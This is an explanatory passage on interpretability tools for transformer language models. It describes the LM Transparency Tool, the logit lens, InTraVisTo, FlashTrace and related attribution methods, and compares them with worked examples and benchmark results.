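The LM Transparency Tool lets users examine a single prediction in a web browser, though studying thousands requires code. Ferrando and Voita built it with Igor Tufanov and Karen Hambardzumyan at Meta and released it in 2024. It draws the route graph for a sentence, and users can click on parts of the graph to see which heads and neurons contributed and which words they promote.

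### One session on the Mary sentence

The steps below follow Tufanov and colleagues' paper and the tool's documentation, Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool*. The documentation lists the same clickable items, but only the paper describes the triangles in step 2 and the two maps in step 6.

1. Choose GPT-2 from the list of models, type in the Mary sentence and run the model.
2. Click the triangle above the final "to", the position where the model predicts the next word.
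3. Read the graph. Circles are nodes, green lines are attention edges, and purple squares are feed-forward blocks.
4. Change the threshold in the "Graph" menu. A lower threshold adds edges.
5. Click a green line to see which head contributes most to that connection and how important the other heads are.
6. Select a head to see its attention map, its contribution map, and the words it promotes and suppresses.
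7. Click a purple square to list the neurons that contributed most there, then click a neuron to see its words.
8. Click a circle to see which words that vector points towards, and which words the last block promoted and suppressed.

The triangle selects a position rather than a word. Given Wang and colleagues' experiments, one would expect a Name Mover head in one of the last layers to carry an edge from "Mary" to the final "to". Whether the edge appears depends on the threshold.

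The user can switch quickly between the routes for different positions. Tufanov and colleagues demonstrate this on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, where some predictions have wide routes that involve many tokens and others have narrow ones.

### Attention map and contribution map

An attention map shows a head's attention weights, which add up to 1 at each position even if the head has almost no influence there. A contribution map shows the importance of what the head moved from each token, and these numbers add up to the head's total importance at that position.

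Suppose two heads have the same attention weights at the final "to". With invented numbers, their maps could look like this:

| Source token | Attention, both heads | Contribution, head A | Contribution, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.008 |

The contribution maps show that head A supplied over ten times as much of the node as the other head. A user could not see this difference in the attention maps, which are identical for the two heads.

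An empty cell in a contribution map can mean that the head moved almost nothing from that token, or that it moved a long vector that pointed away from the node, which also scores 0. If the attention map shows a high weight for that cell, the user may want to check which words the head suppresses.

### Inside a feed-forward block

The route graph treats a feed-forward block as a single edge, although each block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. Leaving out a constant, the block's output is also a sum:

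output = activation of neuron 1 × its output vector + … + activation of neuron 3,072 × its output vector

The tool can therefore score single neurons as well as heads. Tufanov and colleagues point out that earlier tools listed the neurons with the highest activations, which don't necessarily contribute the most. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.4, while a neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 2.

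### The logit lens

The vector in a circle is a list of hundreds of numbers, which nobody can interpret directly. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns it into words by treating it as the model's final vector. It multiplies the vector by the output matrix and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. The user can choose whether to apply the final normalisation first.

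One can project a block's output in the same way. The block promotes the words whose scores its output raises most and suppresses those whose scores it lowers most. For example, suppose a vector has only two entries and the vocabulary only three words. The vector is (1, 2), and a block adds (2, −1):

| Word | Column in the output matrix | Score before | Added by the block | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
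| "Mary" | (2, 0) | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| "John" | (0, 2) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| "the" | (1, 1) | 3 | +1 | 4 |

The top word changes from "John" to "Mary" because the block promotes "Mary" and suppresses "John". The block also promotes "the", adding 1 to its score, but the probability of "the" falls from 24% to 12% because the score of "Mary" rises more.

Ferrando and Voita derived their word lists for the specialised heads in Llama 2-7B from the heads' weights, so it was unclear whether a head promoted or suppressed the words on its list. The tool projects what a component added on a given prompt onto the vocabulary, so a user can see which words the component promoted or suppressed.

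Tufanov and colleagues show two examples from OPT-125m. On a sentence about a war that began in 1732, the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small raise the scores of later years. In the other example, neurons in layer 5 suppress the input token, as Voita and others had reported.

The logit lens works less well for information that isn't about the next word. The S-Inhibition heads, for instance, pass on the position where a name first occurred, and no vocabulary entry stands for a position. The lens may therefore show a meaningless list of words for a vector that later heads depend on.

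### Running the tool in 2026

Tufanov and colleagues wrote the tool in Python with Streamlit, a framework for web applications, and added a custom component to draw the graph. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, records the model's internal values. A configuration file lists the available models and sets a maximum prompt length. In the paper's example, the maximum is 100 characters, enough for the Mary sentence but not for a paragraph.

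At release, the tool supported GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters (about 60 GB at two bytes per parameter). The tool runs on a single machine, and they warn that models too large for one machine might not work.

A user can add any model that TransformerLens supports by editing the configuration file. Adding other models requires new code and is harder than the paper suggests. In *llmtt-experiments*, the GitHub user harshitgupta27 tried to add Llama models trained with LayerSkip, a method that lets a model stop at an early layer. The server code kept calling the TransformerLens functions instead of the custom ones, so harshitgupta27 needed a workaround. *llmtt-experiments* also runs on Macs and adds Llama 3.2 1B.

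One can also get the graph without the interface. For GPT-2 and a threshold of 0.04, the call in Tufanov and colleagues' paper becomes:

```
model = TransformerLensTransparentLlm("gpt2")
model.run([prompt])
graph = build_full_graph(model, threshold=0.04)
```

The import lines printed in the paper don't work because they use the abbreviation "lmtt" instead of the package's full name, llm_transparency_tool.

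Meta no longer seems to maintain the code. In May 2026, SourcePulse's activity page for the project, *llm-transparency-tool*, listed the last change as a year old and showed no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The code was still available, under a licence that forbids commercial use.

It is less clear whether the public demo still works. The demo's page, Facebook's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024), had the status "Running" in September 2025. A copy of the page on another site had the status "Build error" in May 2026, but the problem may be only with the copy. Installing the tool locally is safer for anyone who wants to rely on it.

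### Proposed uses and documented uses

Tufanov and colleagues suggest four uses for the tool:

- finding components that amplify biases
- checking whether a model takes different routes when it behaves well and badly, for example in safety tests
- finding out whether a model calculates the answer to a mathematical problem or has memorised it
- examining what happens when a model gets facts wrong or makes them up

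These are proposals, and no published study seems to have carried out any of them with the tool. The documented findings, such as Ferrando and Voita's on general-purpose and specialised heads or Hakimi and colleagues' on training, come from applying the underlying method to hundreds of sentences or more, which would be impractical to do by hand in the tool.

Testing each proposal would also take more than looking at the graph. For arithmetic, a calculated answer and a memorised one both depend on the numbers in the prompt, so the routes could lead back to the same tokens either way. For bias, the graph can't distinguish components that favour "he" from those that favour "she". The lists of promoted words can suggest candidates, but a user would have to ablate those components to find out whether they amplify the bias.

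Wu and colleagues found that wording alone can change a circuit, so the routes for a prompt that produces good behaviour and one that produces bad behaviour may differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. To compare the two, a researcher would need many prompts of each kind, with similar wording.

The tool is more useful for generating ideas than for testing them. Nakauchi (2026), in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models*, likewise describes it as suitable for exploration and says that confirming a suspected circuit requires causal methods.

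### InTraVisTo: the flow as a Sankey diagram

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a tool with a different display. It draws the flow of information as a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band is proportional to the amount that flows through it. The calculation starts with a flow of 1 at the prediction and divides it on the way down. At each block, the share that goes to the block is:

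share = length of the block's output ÷ (length of the block's output + length of the old vector)

Both lengths are L2 norms. The tool then divides an attention block's flow among the source tokens according to their attention weights, averaged over all heads.

For example, suppose a flow of 1 reaches the final "to" after attention. The attention block's output has length 2 and the old vector has length 8, so 0.20 of the flow goes to attention and 0.80 to the residual connection. If the average attention weights are 0.6 for the start-of-text token, 0.3 for "Mary" and 0.1 for the rest, the attention bands have widths of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

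The widest of these bands leads to the start-of-text token, even if the heads copy almost nothing from it. This could be a serious distortion, since attention sinks are common. Two long vectors that cancel each other also get wide bands.

| | LM Transparency Tool | InTraVisTo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | closeness to the node (L1) | length of the vector (L2) |
| Division among source tokens | by what each head contributed | by average attention weight |
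| What a share refers to | the next node | the whole prediction |
| How the user reduces clutter | threshold | keep only the largest attention bands |
| What the display hides | edges below the threshold, and how much of an edge's contribution reaches the prediction | differences between heads, and cancellation |

InTraVisTo multiplies shares along each path, as ALTI does, so the bands in early layers are thin and hard to read. A diagram of all 32 layers of Mistral-7B would also be very tall, so Brunello and colleagues show only the top five in their example.

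InTraVisTo also has a grid that shows the most likely word for the vector at every layer and position. The grid uses the logit lens, with an improvement for Llama and Mistral models. Unlike GPT-2, these models use separate matrices to turn input tokens into vectors and vectors into output scores. Brunello and colleagues found that the input matrix gives more meaningful words in early layers and the output matrix in late ones, so by default their tool blends the two, moving gradually from the input matrix to the output matrix.

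Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model had to reverse the number 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and a 3. In the grid, the output of the feed-forward block in layer 29 decodes to "8" at the position where the model went wrong. In the Sankey diagram, this block carries 1.7% of the flow, while the other parts of the layer each carry at least 1.8%. They suggest that the model found the right digit but failed to carry it to the output.

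To test this, Brunello and colleagues used a function that the LM Transparency Tool lacks. A user can replace part of an internal vector with the vector for another word and let the model continue. When they replaced the "3" with an "8", the model wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. The graph explorer that Anthropic released with Decode Research also lets users change internal values and watch the output.

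This is weak evidence for their explanation. The difference between 1.7% and 1.8% is tiny, and inserting an "8" into the vector would make the model more likely to write "8" whatever caused the mistake. A better test would be to amplify the output of the block in layer 29 and see whether the model writes the right digit, and whether amplifying other blocks has the same effect.

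## Can the method trace long answers back to the prompt?

The method can't do this by itself, because a route graph explains the prediction of only one token, and current models often write thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. FlashTrace, a newer method that uses the same proximity score, can explain a whole answer at once and trace it back through the reasoning to the prompt. It outputs one score for each prompt token instead of a graph.

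### From a graph to token scores

Ferrando and Voita don't define a score for input tokens, because they left out the step ALTI uses to combine shares across layers. Researchers who want token scores from the routes have to add a step of their own, and they have chosen different ones.

Chen and colleagues pass the importance backward through the residual stream to the input tokens, which resembles ALTI. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, the paper that introduced FlashTrace, use a simpler rule. They take the importance of whatever each position sent directly to the target position and add it up over all heads and layers. For the invented two-layer model that reads "Thank you very", the results are:

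| Token | Share in layer 1 | Share in layer 2 | Direct sum | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank" | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.276 |
| "you" | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.126 |

The direct sum counts the 0.15 from "you" in full, although the vector it entered made up only 72% of the node in layer 2. It also credits a position for its entire vector, including anything that came from other tokens, so if the vector at "store" already contains information about "Mary", "store" gets the credit for it. Two papers that report token scores for information flow routes may therefore be testing different calculations.

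### Where the graph for an answer token ends

Suppose a user asks for the total price of a 2-euro pen and a 5-euro notebook, and the model writes "2 + 5 = 7, so the answer is 7". The graph for the last "7" can lead back to the first "7", but it ends at that token's embedding, because a token that the model has written becomes an ordinary input for later predictions. The prices in the prompt determined the first "7" when the model predicted it after the equals sign, and that prediction has its own graph. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes reasoning tokens as carriers of state between separate cycles of computation.

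A complete explanation would need a graph for every token the model wrote, because a single token's graph leaves out a lot. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, Pan and colleagues recovered 38% of the relevant prompt tokens using scores for the whole answer, but 16% using scores for the last token alone.

Pan and colleagues also measured how reasoning changes the scores. They had Qwen-3 8B follow a value through a chain of variable assignments, once answering directly and once after reasoning step by step. It was right both times. They then traced the answer with AttnLRP, the signed method described earlier, instead of with information flow routes. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the top-scoring tenth fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with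 it.

This evidence is limited because the experiment used a single example. The paper is also inconsistent about the method. Its appendix says the recovery figures came from deleting parts of the input, not from AttnLRP.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the problem affects information flow routes. The paper studies vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. With information flow routes, 53% of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens just before it, including 17% to the token immediately before it. Only 1.0% of the answer's credit reached the image that the question was about.

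The scores can still be right, since the answer "7" does depend on the "7" in the reasoning. But tracing an answer to the previous sentence of the model's own reasoning is little help to someone who wants to know which part of a long document led to it.

### Scoring a whole answer at once

The obvious way to score a long answer is to score each of its tokens and average the results. FlashTrace adds up the vectors first and scores them once. For a set of target tokens S, it calculates:

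- node = sum of the nodes at all positions in S
- contribution of source j = sum of what j added at all positions in S

It then applies the usual proximity formula to these two sums. This saves computation because an attention head transforms the vector at a source position in the same way for every target, and only the attention weight differs:

contribution of j to S = (sum of the attention weights on j) × transformed vector of j

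If three answer tokens give "Mary" attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace adds the weights, multiplies the transformed vector for "Mary" by the total of 0.6, and scores the result once. With N tokens of context, M target tokens and vectors of D numbers, this reduces the work per layer from about M × N × D operations to N × (M + D). For a 2,000-token context, a 1,000-token target and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the work falls from about 8 billion operations to about 10 million.

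The result can differ from the average of the separate scores, because target nodes can cancel when summed. Suppose two answer positions have nodes of 4 and −3, and one prompt token adds 1 to each. Scored separately, the token has proximities of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. After summing, the node is 1 and the contribution is 2, so the proximity is 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation is possible but say they did not see it harm their results.

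### Repeating the calculation from the reasoning

The first pass scores every token that precedes the answer, including the reasoning. FlashTrace then makes the reasoning its new target, with each reasoning token weighted by the score it has just received, and runs the same calculation again. The final score of a prompt token is:

score = score in the first pass + (share of credit on the reasoning in the first pass) × score in the second pass

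For example, suppose the price of the pen gets 0.04 in the first pass and the reasoning gets 0.90. If the price gets 0.20 in the second pass, its final score is 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.22. Further passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues used one repetition in all their main experiments.

The published formulas explain the vectors at the positions of the important reasoning tokens, but the model predicted each of those tokens from the vector one position earlier. In the example, the second pass traces what went into the vector at the first "7", but the model predicted that "7" from the vector at the equals sign.

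### Does FlashTrace find the right tokens?

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with information flow routes on Qwen-3 8B, mostly using 100 correctly answered examples per task. When they applied information flow routes, they scored each answer token separately, averaged the scores, and discarded the scores assigned to the reasoning.

The evaluation used three measures. Recovery is the share of the relevant prompt tokens that appear in the top-scoring tenth. RISE is the average probability that the model still gives to its original output as the prompt's tokens are deleted in 20 steps, starting with the highest scores. MAS adds a penalty to RISE when the sizes of the scores don't match the changes in probability. Lower is better for RISE and MAS.

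| Task | Recovery, routes | Recovery, FlashTrace | RISE, routes | RISE, FlashTrace | MAS, routes | MAS, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inserted facts (mean of 6 tests) | 34% | 37% | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| Variable tracking (mean of 4 tests) | 19% | 66% | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| HotpotQA | 27% | 38% | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| MoreHopQA (multi-step questions) | not measured | not measured | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.205 |
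| MATH (competition problems) | not measured | not measured | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.490 | 0.446 |

FlashTrace is far better than the routes at recovering the relevant tokens in variable tracking, where the model has to follow a chain. The two methods are much closer on the deletion measures, and the routes beat FlashTrace on MAS in 6 of the 11 tests in the first three rows. The deletion measures may be too coarse to show the difference in variable tracking, because they use the joint probability of everything the model wrote. That probability could collapse after the loss of a few important tokens, whether or not the rest of the chain is still there.

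The routes also did well against older methods. AttnLRP recovered 20% of the relevant tokens in variable tracking, about as many as the routes, but its mean RISE there was 0.335. Results on Llama-3.1 8B were similar. On MATH, its RISE was 0.435 for the routes, 0.391 for FlashTrace and 0.473 for AttnLRP.

On a set of Python exercises, the routes had a RISE of 0.707 and FlashTrace had 0.013. The comparison looks unfair because Pan and colleagues describe the baselines as explaining only the last line of the code, while FlashTrace explained all of it.

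### How much does the repetition add?

In Pan and colleagues' results for MoreHopQA, recursion barely changed the scores, although they write that it improves them significantly. One repetition moved RISE from 0.127 to 0.128 and MAS from 0.209 to 0.205. Most of the improvement over the routes on this task must therefore come from summing the answer before scoring it.

They also ran the full routes calculation separately for every reasoning token. This gave a RISE of 0.116 and a MAS of 0.193, slightly better than FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds compared with FlashTrace's 0.72. The original importance score can therefore trace an answer through reasoning when applied repeatedly, and the main advantage of FlashTrace is speed.

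That advantage grows with the length of the target. For a target of 5,000 tokens after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and computing the routes took over 38 minutes, on a machine with five A800 GPUs. On HotpotQA with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds and the routes took 5.10 seconds.

Memory can still be a problem, because FlashTrace needs the attention weights of every layer. For Qwen-3 4B with 2,048 tokens, storing them brought peak memory use to 35 GiB. Recalculating each layer's weights when needed cut this to 13 GiB but made the method 42% slower.

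Pan and colleagues report two kinds of failure. When many tokens each supply a little of the evidence, each gets little credit, and important tokens can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also get more credit than their meaning warrants.

### The routes as a baseline in other work

Pan and colleagues were testing their own method, as were the researchers who ran the other 2026 comparisons, so none of these results comes from a neutral party.

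Chen and colleagues' test, which blanked out tokens in order of relevance, was the most favourable to the routes. The routes almost matched the team's own method, UNPACK. The order from the routes was better than the reverse order for 99% of the 300 sentences, compared with 100% for UNPACK. But each sentence had only 8 to 45 tokens, and the model predicted a single word, so the test doesn't show how well the routes would work on long answers.

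The same paper shows a drawback of scores that can't be negative. In the Mary sentence, the second "John" helps the model avoid answering "John". The routes gave the first occurrence of the repeated name 11.2% of the credit and the second 4.8%, but the lower score doesn't show that the second occurrence counted against the name. UNPACK gave the second occurrence a negative score in three of five Pythia models.

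Yuan and colleagues tested the routes and FlashTrace against their own method, VTRACE, on six sets of questions about images. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answer. They blurred parts of the image and blanked out words of the question in order of their scores (deletion, lower is better), then restored them in the same order (insertion, higher is better). These are the mean RISE scores:

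| Method | Deletion, image and text | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image only | Insertion, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.249 | 0.536 | 0.389 | 0.577 |
| AttnLRP | 0.240 | 0.549 | 0.376 | 0.585 |
| FlashTrace | 0.224 | 0.573 | 0.382 | 0.585 |
| VTRACE | 0.182 | 0.614 | 0.338 | 0.636 |

The ranking is less clear in other models. With InternVL3.5-8B, information flow routes beat FlashTrace on insertion of image and text in two of three question sets, and FlashTrace narrowly beat VTRACE on one deletion test.

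VTRACE first calculates each token's direct contribution to every later token, using projection instead of L1 distance. It then adds up the contributions along all paths between them. If a prompt token contributes 0.5 to a reasoning token, which contributes 0.8 to the answer, and the prompt token also contributes 0.1 directly, its total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Finally, VTRACE masks the image and the question to measure how much each matters, and rescales their scores to match. This last step resembles the test, which gives VTRACE some advantage when image and text compete, but it can't affect the image-only results.

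The sum over paths matters most. Without it, VTRACE scored 0.273 on deletion and 0.470 on insertion for image and text, worse than the routes. Adding the same sum to the routes improved them too. The routes therefore seem to do worse here more because they stop after one step than because of their importance score.

Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that one repetition may not be enough. The image received 0.7% of the answer's credit when only direct contributions were counted, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Pan and colleagues saw no benefit beyond one repetition, but they tested this only on MoreHopQA, where even the first repetition made little difference.

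### The risk in adding up all paths

Adding up every path can favour early tokens simply because more paths start from them. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows this for older methods based on attention weights. In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the final position from the token before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ lead there from a token 100 positions back.

Their own method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best path. Each step's resistance is 1 divided by its weight, and a path's resistance is the sum of its steps' resistances. Two steps with weights of 0.5 have a total resistance of 4, while steps of 0.9 and 0.01 have a total of about 101, so one weak step rules out a path.

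Jin and colleagues replaced single words in 576 prompts and measured how much the answer changed. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with up to 4 billion parameters. Across nine sets of prompts, RIFT's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these changes. Attention rollout, which adds up all paths, never exceeded 0.37 and mostly ranked tokens by position. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT ranked the word containing the answer first in 115 of 128 prompts.

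*RIFT* mentions information flow routes as related work but doesn't test them, so it gives no score for the method. Its prompts had at most 307 tokens and its answers had only one, so it doesn't test reasoning either. One result relevant to the routes is that weighting attention by the length of the vectors it moves, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, didn't help. On the Wikipedia questions, it lowered the correlations from 0.68 to 0.57 and from 0.67 to 0.65.

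VTRACE could have the same bias towards early tokens. Between two tokens 21 positions apart, there are about a million forward paths through the tokens in between. Some of the credit that VTRACE moves back to the prompt may reflect the number of paths. That can't be the whole explanation, because including longer paths also improved the rankings within the image patches and within the question words.

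### What a token score leaves out

Token scores are easier to test than a graph, because anyone can delete the top-scoring words and check how the model's output changes. They also remain readable for long texts because they can be shown as shading over the words, whereas a route graph for a 5,000-token text could have thousands of edges.

But a score of 0.2 for "Mary" could mean that one head copied the name to the last position or that 50 heads each contributed a little. Two words can also get equal scores when one supplied the answer and the other only helped the model locate it. Token scores don't reveal previous-token heads, subword-merging heads or heads specialised for code, so they could not have led to Ferrando and Voita's findings about Llama 2-7B.

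Pan and colleagues suggest running FlashTrace first to locate the parts of the input that matter, then analysing the model's internal features there. The same approach would work with route graphs. A researcher could use FlashTrace to pick out the few reasoning tokens that mattered most, then draw the graph for the prediction of each one.
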